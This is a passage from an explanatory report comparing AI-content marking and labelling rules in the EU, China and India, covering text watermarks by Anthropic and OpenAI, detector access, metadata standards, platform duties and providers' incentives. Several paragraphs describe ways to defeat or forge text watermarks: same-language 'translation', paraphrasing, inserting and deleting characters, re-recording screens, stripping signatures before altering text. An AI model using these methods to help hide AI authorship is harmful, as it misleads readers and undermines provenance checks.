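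The European Commission's own exemption for short outputs seems narrower. Its examples are single words, image captions and labels on buttons, all far shorter than a 150-word review. A provider that hasn't signed the Code might therefore have to explain why it left such a review unmarked.

Companies that supply a model can also sign the Code, although Article 50(2) doesn't oblige them to mark anything. The Code encourages them to watermark at the model level so that applications built on the model can comply more easily. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models have extra safety duties under another part of the Act, and the Commission says those duties may sometimes include marking.

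### What needs no mark

The Guidelines exempt several kinds of output, either because they are unlikely to deceive anyone or because the AI has hardly changed a person's work.

| Output | Does it need a mark under Article 50(2)? |
|---|---|
| Source code | No, and comments that form an integral part of the code may be exempt too |
| Single words, captions and labels | No |
| Messages that only machines read | No |
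| Drafts inside a closed production process, such as film-making | No, but the finished work needs one |
| Strictly technical documents for a company's internal use | No, if only a limited, predefined group of professionals sees them and safeguards keep them inside |
| Grammar correction, transcription and translation | No |
| Summaries | Yes |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |

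Marking code is one of the hardest technical problems because a program offers few free choices of wording, but the rules exempt code. A coding assistant such as OpenAI's Codex therefore needs to mark its longer explanations but not the programs it writes.

The exemption for translation is harder to apply. The Commission treats translation as a minor alteration that leaves the meaning intact, but a model's translation normally carries the full watermark. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that an exemption from the duty to mark doesn't forbid marking, and considers it reasonable at scale for Anthropic not to separate fully AI-generated text from text to which Claude only contributed. To use the exemption, a provider would have to recognise translation requests and switch the watermark off for them. Users could then avoid the watermark by asking for a "translation"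 of an English text into English.

The Guidelines are also slightly inconsistent about translations. They exempt AI translations from the provider's machine-readable mark, but they list a translated article among the texts that need no visible label because a person has reviewed them. This suggests that an unreviewed translation of a news article might need a visible label even though it is exempt from the provider's mark.

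### Building on someone else's model

If a small company builds a writing assistant on Claude or an OpenAI model and sells it in the EU under its own name, it is the assistant's provider and must mark the output, even though it may have no control over how the model chooses words. The European Commission therefore lets it rely on a mark from the model's developer or a specialist supplier, but the company remains responsible for showing that the mark meets the legal requirements.

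This helps explain why OpenAI can leave its text watermark off by default for API customers. When OpenAI supplies only the model, the customer that builds a system with it must mark the output. That customer can switch on OpenAI's watermark, reword the text to add its own, or use another model. Text from supported Claude models already carries a watermark.

The customer also needs a detector. The Code lets it use the model developer's detector and test results, but the customer must still make sure that people who see its text can check it as the law requires. If OpenAI refused a Spanish fact-checker access to its text detector, the company behind the writing assistant could have a compliance problem that it had no power to solve.

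A developer that publishes only a model's weights has no duty under Article 50(2), but whoever turns them into a chatbot for the EU market does. A developer that releases a complete system has the duty even if the licence is open-source. A company that retrains an existing system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new version and takes on the duty. If the retraining erased a mark in the weights, the company would have to add another, most easily during decoding.

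The law is less clear about text that crosses borders. The AI Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output, but the Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use doesn't by itself bring a company under the Act if it doesn't offer the system in the EU. ChatGPT is on the EU market, so this limit doesn't obviously protect OpenAI when someone in New York generates an unmarked article for a website in Paris. OpenAI's practice of marking by the user's location seems to rest on a narrower reading of the law that nobody has tested in court.

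### Why no method meets every requirement

Puccetti's study for the Commission assesses watermarks, structural marking, metadata, logging and classifiers against five requirements. Four come from Article 50(2), and he adds a fifth, accessibility, from Article 50(5), which requires that people receive the information clearly.

He defines the five as follows:

- Effectiveness is how well a method separates AI-generated from human text.
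- Robustness is how mature the method is and how well it withstands editing.
- Reliability is how consistently it works across different uses, and how hard the mark is to forge.
- Accessibility is how easily people can run a check and understand the answer.
- Interoperability is whether one check can cover every provider and technology.

Puccetti concludes that the methods come close to meeting each requirement individually, but none meets all five. All could be accessible, but none can be interoperable unless providers reach agreements with each other and with regulators. Robustness conflicts with reliability, because a mark that survives editing also survives a forger's changes, while a mark that nobody can forge is easy to remove. Souverain compared watermarks for language models with the Act's four standards in 2025 and also found none that met them all.

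Puccetti's study and the Code use "reliability" differently. Bontcheva and colleagues use it for accuracy on unaltered content and treat forgery as part of robustness. A company could therefore truthfully call a watermark reliable under the Code even if it would fail Puccetti's test because it is easy to forge. Under the Code, companies also judge their marks together instead of testing each one against every requirement, so a weak watermark can pass if signed metadata makes up for it. That approach works for an image file but not for free-form text, which has only one layer of marking.

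For general chatbots, Puccetti suggests metadata and watermarks together, perhaps with logging and a classifier. For a narrower tool, such as a product's help assistant, he suggests a watermark. For sensitive documents, such as AI-written medical reports, he favours metadata, because a hospital needs to know that nobody has altered a report, and a signature can show this while a watermark can't.

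### Why adding a signature doesn't stop spoofing

A watermark survives copying and a signature exposes changes, but using both doesn't make them cover each other's weaknesses, because a forger can choose which of the two to keep.

In the earlier example, a forger inserted "not" into a drug-trial summary that Claude had written. If the summary had come as a PDF with a valid signature, the forger could have copied the text out, leaving the signature behind, and then added the word. A detector would still find the watermark, and readers would blame Anthropic for the false warning.

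The signature would have exposed the change if it were still there. Its absence doesn't show that someone tampered with the text, because honest people also lose signatures when they copy a paragraph into an email. If a checker refused to trust watermarked text that has no signature, this would defeat the forger but also make the watermark useless, since its purpose is to identify text that has lost its signature. This is why Puccetti finds that combining the two doesn't fully remove the weaknesses of either.

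Detectors can limit the damage by showing whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, which the Code requires where technically feasible. A journalist who sees that only the watermark is present can treat the text as possibly altered and ask the company for the original. If the company had logged the output, it could compare the two versions and find the changed word. Without a log, it might be unable to show what its system wrote.

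### Who may check a text

Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone decides to verify a text and opens a detector. Under this interpretation, software does not have to tell readers about a watermark when they open a page. Readers can find out by using a detector, but they have to suspect something first.

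Signatories of the Code must offer the general public detection for images, audio and video that the public may see. Large providers must do so for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests, but not regulators, the media, researchers or civil society groups.

The Code makes an exception for text because watermarks in free-form text can give misleading or uncertain results. A signatory may limit access to its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. This restriction should end once more reliable detectors have become standard.

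Anthropic and OpenAI both use this exception. Anthropic gives access to groups such as journalists and educational bodies, and to some business customers, while OpenAI gives access to researchers and expert organisations. Others can register their interest with Anthropic, which says it plans to expand access over time.

The restriction makes the marks harder to remove or forge, but it fits poorly with the Commission's view that providers must make detection available to the people who may see the content. The Code's list of experts also leaves out students accused of using AI.

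The Code adds some protections for those who do get access. A company that runs a detector must delete the submitted text immediately after the check and may not use it for unrelated purposes. On request, it must supply a signed copy of the result with a hash of the text and the time of the check. An accused student could use this to confirm which version of an essay a college had tested. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must recognise the old marks. If the company closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

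### One question for many detectors

A fact-checker with a suspicious text usually doesn't know which model might have written it. Today she would have to apply to each provider and run a separate check with each. Signatories of the Code must make this easier by 2 February 2027, by adopting at least one of four solutions:

1. A standard access method lets one program send a text to the relevant detectors and understand their answers.
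2. A public signpost in the content tells any reader's software which detector to use, without revealing the secret key.
3. A consortium of providers runs a shared detector that other signatories can join.
4. Another solution makes detectors work together about as well as the first three do.

Puccetti's study describes two ways to organise such a service. With a centralised verifier, a trusted authority runs one public website. The site first looks for authentic metadata and, if it finds none, passes the text to every participating provider's detector. With a decentralised verifier, several trusted third parties offer the same kind of service, which requires less standardisation from the providers. Participation in the centralised version would be voluntary, so a negative result would not rule out that the text came from a model outside the scheme.

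Checking a text with many detectors also produces more false alarms. If 20 detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 18% of unmarked texts will trigger at least one of them. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, each detector would need a rate of about one in 2,000. By the rough method used earlier for textGrain, this stricter threshold would cut detection of unedited 200-token passages from 80% to about 45%. A shared detector that simply adds up the providers' results could therefore perform worse than each provider's detector does alone.

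A signpost avoids this problem because the software needs to query only one provider. It is easy to add to an image, which has room for a second watermark. In plain text, a simple clean-up would remove a signpost made of invisible characters, and a signpost in the choice of words would use up some of the freedom in wording that the main watermark needs. Anyone could read a signpost, so a forger could probably learn to copy it. The first and third options look more practical for text, provided whoever runs them sets one threshold for the combined result.

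The other difficulty is privacy, because a central verifier would have to send a confidential letter to every participating company to check it. The Code encourages providers to accept a derivative that doesn't reveal the meaning instead of the text. This isn't easy to arrange, because most current text detectors need the exact tokens in order. Until someone solves this problem, a central service is better suited to published articles than to private messages.

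### The dates and the first days of enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the AI Act gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duty. The amendment didn't delay the deployers' duty to label deepfakes and public-interest text, or the rule that chatbots must make clear they are machines.

| Date | What applies |
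|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New AI systems must mark their output, and deployers must label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before August must mark their output too |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the Code must have a solution that makes their detectors interoperable |

Nobody has to add marks to output generated before 2 August. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date also counts, so an article that a model wrote in July needs a label if a website publishes it unreviewed in September.

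The EU's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. National authorities supervise most other companies, including those that build applications on someone else's model. Anyone can file a complaint. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

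Signing the Code makes supervision more predictable. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* reports that the Commission has found the Code adequate, so the authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. A company that hasn't signed can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects it to compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Roughly 190 companies have committed to the framework, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*. Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

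On the day the December deadline passed, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marks and detailed rules for interoperable detection. Companies therefore have to comply before the technical tests are complete. Until then, the Code lets signatories rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review.

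The same report describes Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October, as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a violation or stop using a system, and impose fines. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) covered the new duties for Polish readers on 2 December. 凤凰网科技 mentions no investigation or fine over a missing mark, but its report dates from the day of the deadline, so it is very weak evidence of whether companies comply. An inspector could test images and sound files with public tools, but would need the provider's detector to test text. Signatories of the Code must let the authorities use their detectors free of charge.

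## Chinese and Indian rules: duties that reach the platform

China and India both require platforms to label AI content. China also places duties on AI services, app stores and users, and its rules cover text. India places most duties on platforms, and its labelling rules apply only to realistic pictures, sound and video. In the EU, by contrast, Article 50 does not require a social network that merely hosts a post to look for a provenance mark, preserve it or show readers a label.

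China's Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content set out who must do what, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how labels must look and what information files must contain. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Platforms already had a narrower duty, dating from March 2022, to label any unlabelled synthetic content they discovered, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (OCPL, 2026).

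### Visible and hidden labels in China

Chinese law distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's data. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in English from AGORA, require a service to add an explicit label if its output could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, writing assistants, image generators and music generators, so most consumer services probably need explicit labels.

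Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard, which requires a written label to include "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised". On a picture, the label goes at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels for a picture of 1,080 by 1,920. A video's label must appear on the opening frame and stay visible for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

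For text, a provider can put the notice at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in the middle, or use a small raised "AI". It can also leave the text unmarked and show a permanent notice in the chat window, such as a line reading "AI-generated" below the conversation, though that line isn't copied when someone copies a paragraph. When a service lets users download, copy or export content, the files must contain a visible label. It isn't clear whether text on a clipboard counts as a file, and users can easily delete the label.

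The Measures require providers to put implicit labels in the metadata of generated files but only encourage them to add watermarks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, considered hidden marks in text and watermarks in multimedia files technically difficult or potentially costly for companies, according to its March 2025 questions and answers, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their text watermarks more than a year later, but a Chinese chatbot still doesn't have to leave any signal in its choice of words.

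### What the metadata records

The standard requires a field called "AIGC" in each file, with these entries:

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects it is |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the company whose service generated the content |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the item |
| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the platform that distributes it |
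| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the generating company and the platform |

When a Chinese video generator makes a clip, it writes a 1, its own code and a number for the clip in the file's record. It also temporarily fills the platform's two entries with its own details. A video site that receives the clip must then add its own name or number. A file may contain only one such record, with room for one platform, so a second site would apparently overwrite the first site's details. A C2PA record, by contrast, can keep a history of edits.

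The Chinese record is also easier to forge because the signature is optional. Anyone who can edit metadata could mark a genuine video as AI-generated and name an innocent company as its producer. The Measures forbid this, but a platform would have trouble detecting the forgery unless the company had used the reserved entry or could look up the clip's number in its own records.

Companies had little time for some of the technical work. On 28 August 2025, the committee behind the standard adopted its guide to placing the record in JPEG, PNG and other image files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content*. The rules took effect four days later.

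### Confirmed, possible or suspected

A Chinese platform must check the metadata of uploaded files and give users a way to declare AI content. The notice it shows beside a post depends on what it finds. Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls the three classes of AI content confirmed, possible and suspected.

| Class | Evidence | What the notice must tell readers | Label value |
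|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| Possible | No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | No such metadata or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated | 3 |

In all three cases the platform must also write the content's class and its own details into the file's metadata. Oddly, when an uploader declares that content is AI-generated, the platform marks it only as content that "may be" AI-generated, but it treats unsigned metadata as confirmation.

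This system works much better for files than for text. A paragraph pasted into a post has no file metadata, so the platform can't confirm its origin using the method in the Measures. It has to rely on the user's honesty or its own suspicion. The Measures also don't explain where the platform should record the result when there is no file.

A platform might wrongly suspect that an illustrator's drawing is AI-generated and write a 3 into the file. If she later downloads that copy and sends it to a client, the mark will still be in it. The Measures set out no appeal procedure, and neither they nor the standard specifies how accurate a platform's detection must be.

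### App stores, users and files without visible labels

App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents. Providers also submit labelling documents when they register algorithms or undergo safety assessments. These checks give regulators some influence before a service reaches the public, but documents can't show whether every later version labels its output.

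Users must declare AI content when they publish it. The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to offer tools for doing so. This goes further than the EU's Article 50, which does not expressly ban removing marks.

Users can lawfully get a picture with no visible label, for example when an advertising designer doesn't want "AI-generated" across the corner of a draft poster. The provider can supply an image without the label if its user agreement makes the designer responsible for labelling and the provider keeps logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. The metadata must stay in place, as OCPL points out, and the designer must declare the AI use before publishing the poster.

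The logs can be used to trace people as well as content. In *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* (Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos, 2026), three staff members of WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, point out that China also requires users to register under their real names. A political video's content number can therefore lead to the person who made it. This is a serious danger in a country that punishes political speech, even if the labels are accurate.

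### Compliance in China

OCPL examined the system after nearly ten months and found that companies' commercial interests shaped how they labelled content. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, handles labels differently across three services. Dramart explains the legal requirements to users who want files without visible labels. Dreamina puts visible marks on free users' pictures and sells unmarked ones to subscribers. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0 adds no visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

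Labels are easy to remove. Programs that erase visible marks are free on GitHub and sold on the shopping site Taobao, and some AI companies' editing tools can erase the marks those same companies add. A screenshot does not keep the metadata.

Platforms miss much of what remains. After a CAC campaign in February 2026, a researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a large social network. In early June, during another campaign, OCPL still found many there and on WeChat's video channels. Neither search was a systematic audit, so they show that unlabelled videos persisted but not how common they were.

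The government reports that one campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. The difference in scale suggests that platforms have to do most of the routine enforcement themselves. It doesn't give a failure rate, because most of the videos are presumably genuine or correctly labelled, and the removed items included other kinds of banned content.

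Rednote has its own reasons to try, because automated accounts threaten a network that people join for advice from other people. It reported handling more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. A video site that earns money from traffic may have less reason to discourage synthetic videos.

All this checking also produces wrong labels. Users of Rednote and the microblogging site Weibo complain that the platforms flag posts they wrote themselves, often using popular templates, and some digital artists now stream their work live to prove they drew it. Rednote receives over nine million posts a day. If nine in ten were human work, running a detector with a 1% false-positive rate on every post would wrongly flag about 81,000 a day.

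Punishment for harmful text doesn't depend on these labels. In March 2025, before the Measures took effect, a man surnamed Xu used an app to generate an article about a celebrity's supposed gambling losses and spread it online. Police detained him for eight days for spreading a rumour, Geopolitechs reports.

### Which content India covers

India amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026 through notification G.S.R. 120(E), and the changes took effect ten days later. The rules govern online intermediaries, which are services that carry or store other people's content, such as social networks and file hosts.

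The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information". Rule 2(1)(wa), as given in Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, sets three conditions:

- It is audio, visual or audio-visual, and someone has used a computer to create or alter it.
- It appears real, authentic or true.
- It depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one.

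The rules don't cover AI-written text, though some accounts say they do. The definition includes only audio and visual information, and the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026) notes that the ministry's FAQs confirm that pure text falls outside it. The confusion is understandable, because the October 2025 draft was broad enough to include text. In August 2026, the minister Jitin Prasada also named synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes when he described the rules to parliament, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

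Text can still matter as part of something else, such as a misleading caption that helps make a synthetic video deceptive, or a forged official letter, which is banned as a false document. Ordinary law also applies to AI-written text, so a platform may have to remove a defamatory post whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The definition covers any realistic fake made with a computer, even one made without AI, by hand in an image editor, as Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* points out. It leaves out routine good-faith changes such as colour correction, compression, subtitles and translation, provided they don't materially alter the content. It also exempts presentations and teaching materials made in good faith. A cartoon dragon needs no label because nobody would mistake it for a real event, but it is less clear whether satire that looks real needs one.

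### Labels, declarations and checks in India

India requires services to use reasonable technical measures to stop people from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content. Such content includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, false documents and deceptive fakes of real people or events. Other synthetic content is allowed but needs a prominent label, which for audio is a spoken notice at the start.

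India's draft rules would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the content. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, that is a full-width band 192 pixels high. The final rules let the service choose the size, so they are more practical than the draft but less exact than China's.

Permitted content must also carry permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible". The rules don't define feasibility, which matters because metadata is easily lost. The identifier must point to the intermediary's system that made or altered the content, but it need not record what the AI did.

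India's rules bar services from helping users remove these marks. *IT Act & Rules*, a copy of FAQs from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), lists a "remove watermark" button and an option to export without metadata as examples. Dreamina's paid tier, which has no visible labels, can comply with China's rules but would probably be unlawful in India for realistic content.

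Large social media platforms have further duties before a user's upload appears:

1. They must ask the user whether the content is synthetic.
2. They must use suitable technical measures, such as automated tools, to check the answer.
3. If the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic, they must label it.

A platform that knowingly allows content that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it, can no longer claim to have exercised due diligence. It then risks losing "safe harbour", its legal immunity under section 79 of the Information Technology Act for what users post. Removing content to comply with the rules doesn't endanger that immunity.

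### Shorter deadlines

The amendment also cut the time that intermediaries have to respond to orders and complaints:

| What the intermediary receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or altered images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
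| Most other requests to remove content that the rules forbid | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Platforms must remove content within three hours of an official's notice. The rule covers all unlawful information, including text. In August, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described the deadline as a proposal, but it had applied since February.

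### Detection as a legal duty

The Indian government's case for its rules starts with the speed and realism of AI-generated content. MeitY cites fraud through impersonation, fake intimate images and misinformation that threatens public order. Officials told Singh that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. Checking users' declarations also makes sense, since dishonest uploaders won't admit to using AI. The government has introduced two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026).

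WITNESS objects to making unreliable detection part of a legal duty. WITNESS (2025) asked the ministry to drop automated verification from the draft, but the ministry kept it. *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (WITNESS, 2026) then argued that detectors give inconsistent results across file types and settings, and that a platform could mistakenly label or remove genuine evidence of human-rights abuses. The rules don't require the platform to tell the user about the mistake or hear an appeal.

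Alimardani and colleagues describe a blurry video from December 2025 that showed a protester facing security forces in Tehran. Someone sharpened the image with AI, and the Iranian government cited the traces of editing as proof that the scene was fake, although fact-checkers had verified it from several angles. India's exemption for good-faith enhancement might cover such an edit. But a detector can show only that AI was involved, so a person would still have to decide whether the edit changed anything important.

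The penalties also push platforms towards labelling too much. If a platform expected a missed fake to cost it 50 times as much as a wrong label on a genuine video, it would save money by labelling every video with more than about a 2% chance of being synthetic. If most of the labelled videos were genuine, viewers would soon learn to ignore the label.

The rules require reasonable and proportionate measures, and the penalty applies to platforms that act knowingly. A platform that runs a good detector and honestly misses a fake therefore has a strong defence. Alimardani and colleagues overstate the risk somewhat when they write that platforms' legal protection depends on whether their detection tools work. However, Nishith Desai Associates note that the rules don't define knowledge or explain whether a platform could lose its immunity over an innocent miss. Cautious lawyers will probably advise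 platforms to over-label until a court decides.

WITNESS also wants the metadata to follow an open standard such as C2PA. India's rules let each service use its own format, so one platform may be unable to read another's identifier. They forbid removing the metadata but don't require a signature that would reveal changes to it. China's metadata has the same format everywhere, which makes it more useful to Chinese platforms, although its signature is also optional.

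The rules apply to intermediaries that offer a "computer resource" for creating synthetic content, and WITNESS accepts that this wording might reach AI developers. Another complaint, that the duties don't cover the companies that build AI models, is therefore only partly right. An online image generator with users in India has good reason to label its output. A company that only publishes model weights, or sells model access to another business, has a better argument that it isn't an intermediary.

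### Court challenges in India

Courts are now examining how India removes content, though the cases concern takedowns more than labels. *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond* (Benwal, 2026) reports on the comedian Kunal Kamra's challenge to the Sahyog portal, through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices to platforms, and to a related amendment to the IT Rules. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (April 2026) criticises the portal's lack of transparency and safeguards, and opposes further changes that the government had proposed to the rules.

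In October, a high court held that the authorities must notify users affected by takedown orders, even though the rules don't require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). The ruling partly addresses WITNESS's complaint about due process, but because it concerns government orders, it may not cover a platform's own decision to label or block a video.

The most relevant case for automated checks began in November, when the legal news service LiveLaw (2026) asked the Delhi High Court to restore access in India to two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Its petition also challenges mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules. The court issued notice on 19 November, asking the other side to respond, but has not yet decided whether the rules are valid.

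Critics can draw on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, in which the Supreme Court tied a platform's duty to remove content mainly to orders from a court or the government. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) argues that the new rules formally keep this structure but allow so little time to comply that they change how it works. The argument applies even more strongly to pre-publication checks, which happen without any order.

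### One post and one video under three legal systems

Suppose a private citizen, shortly before an election, asks a chatbot for a 300-word attack on a candidate's tax plan and pastes it into a post on a large social network. Another citizen uses a video generator to make a realistic clip of the candidate withdrawing from the race. Both AI services operate in the country concerned, and the EU provider has signed the Code.

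| | European Union | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text post: who must mark it** | The chatbot's provider, with a watermark | The provider, with a visible notice; the user must declare AI use | Nobody |
| **Who must check it** | Nobody specifically | The platform | Nobody, as far as AI origin is concerned |
| **What the reader sees** | Usually no label | "May be" or "suspected" AI, or nothing if the user stays silent and the platform misses it | No label |
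| **If someone paraphrases it first** | The watermark may disappear | The platform has less evidence to go on | Nothing changes |
| **Video: who must mark it** | The generator's provider, with signed metadata and a watermark | The provider, with a visible label and metadata; the user must declare AI use | If the clip is lawful, the generating service, with a visible label and, where feasible, metadata; the user must declare it |
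| **Who must check it** | Nobody specifically, though very large platforms must reduce the risks from such fakes | The platform | The platform, before publication |
| **What the viewer sees** | A label only if the platform adds one | An AI notice if the platform finds the metadata | Nothing if the platform blocks the clip as a deceptive fake |

Who publishes the content matters most in the EU. If a political party posted the same text in a professional capacity, readers would probably still see no label, because party staff would normally check such an attack and the exception for reviewed text could then apply. The party would have to label the video, because that exception doesn't cover deepfakes.

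Paraphrasing the post weakens the evidence of its origin more than it changes anyone's legal duties. Replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms would probably hide the watermark from OpenAI's detector, but the provider has still complied if its watermark was as robust as the law requires. If the citizen rewords the post with a second chatbot, that chatbot's provider may have to add its own mark. This isn't certain, because the European Commission requires a mark for rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning, and a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

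In China, text reworded by another model still counts as AI-generated, and the person who posts it must still declare it. The Measures don't state how much a person must rewrite by hand before they no longer have to declare it. The platform may never find out that the text is AI-generated, because the new version has no visible notice and the original wording had no hidden mark. The platform could also wrongly label another post as "suspected" AI-generated when a person wrote it alone.

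Indian law doesn't require a mark on the text, so there is no mandatory mark for paraphrasing to remove. Paraphrasing also wouldn't protect an unlawful post from removal. If the post defames the candidate and a court orders the platform to take it down, the platform has three hours to do so, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the post.

Rewording the video's script before generating the clip doesn't avoid the marks in any of the three systems, because they apply to the finished video. Re-recording the screen is more effective. In the EU, the watermark may survive re-recording, but the signed record doesn't. In China, the platform would lose the metadata it needs for a confirmed label, but it might still recognise a visible mark or other traces. An Indian platform would have to rely on its detector and the uploader's answer.

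Under India's rules, what the platform must do depends on whether the video deceives people. The fake withdrawal shows a real candidate making a false announcement, so the platform has to try to keep it off the site instead of just labelling it. If the candidate's own campaign used AI to make a realistic video of a speech she had approved, the platform could publish it with a label.

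## What each party gains and loses by marking

These laws assign duties to companies that may gain little by carrying them out. A company that watermarks its model's text does the work and risks annoying its customers, while much of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and readers who may never use the model.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before it released one. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the tool for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," a person familiar with the project said, according to OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*.

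The Journal's article, which Willison quotes, also describes two surveys from April 2023. In one that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't. These results are compatible, because someone can want to know when others use AI but not want their own text marked.

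In public, OpenAI gave broader reasons for waiting. A spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it had "important risks" (Ha, 2024, *OpenAI says it’s taking a ‘deliberate approach’ to releasing tools*). One risk was that the mark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language (Tom's Guide, *Watch out, students!*).

Another concern was that users could easily defeat the mark by translating the text or rewording it with a different model. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then delete those characters. Deleting them disrupts the sequence of tokens that the detector relies on.

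These concerns were reasonable. Rewording and translation still weakened the mark when OpenAI introduced textGrain in October 2026. Both the technology and the law had changed since 2024. OpenAI says it extended its provenance work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

### The cost of marking alone

Suppose two chatbots have equal shares of the market and only one adds a watermark. If 30% of its users move a third of their use to the other, the marked chatbot loses 10% of its business and its rival grows by 10%. If both add watermarks, users gain nothing by switching, and neither company loses. But whatever the other company does, each gets more business by leaving its own text unmarked, so without a law or an agreement, probably neither will add a watermark.

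The users who leave a provider because it marks its text would probably include many who want to hide their use of AI. The provider would lose their business, and its detector would miss the texts that teachers most want to identify. Willison concluded in 2024 that, with several good models available, watermarks were both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

Companies have less reason to leave text unmarked when the law requires all of them to mark it. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. If it left its European text unmarked while its rivals complied, it might gain 10% more business there, equal to 2% of its worldwide revenue. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is 3% of worldwide turnover, so it could lose more than it gained. But the extra business could continue for years, and the company would be fined only if a regulator acted.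 The duty therefore works only if companies expect regulators to enforce it.

Even strict enforcement wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people in the EU could still run an unmarked open-weight model and companies would still compete for customers outside the EU.

### Worldwide or only in Europe

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region. It could add a regional limit later, since it says it will "continue to evaluate different approaches". OpenAI began with the EU to learn from use and feedback.

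OpenAI's rollout shows that a provider can set a regional default in its own products. This is harder when people use a model through other companies' applications, because the provider may not know where those users are. OpenAI avoids this problem by leaving the mark off for API customers unless they turn it on. According to Rijo, the company says this lets customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations".

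Anthropic's approach carries less legal risk than OpenAI's but more commercial risk. If a court decided that an article generated in New York for a Paris website needed a mark, text from supported Claude models would already have one. However, OpenAI's customers outside the EU have no new mark to object to.

These customers now face a situation like the one in OpenAI's survey, except that Claude is marked and its rival ChatGPT is not. After Anthropic's announcement, dozens of users said on X and Reddit that they were cancelling their subscriptions, but Business Insider confirmed only four cancellations (DesignRush, 2026). These counts don't include people who quietly used Claude less, but they are no evidence of a loss close to 30%. People may have overstated their reaction in the survey, or they may care more about a model's abilities than about its watermark.

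### What a provider can do with its own mark

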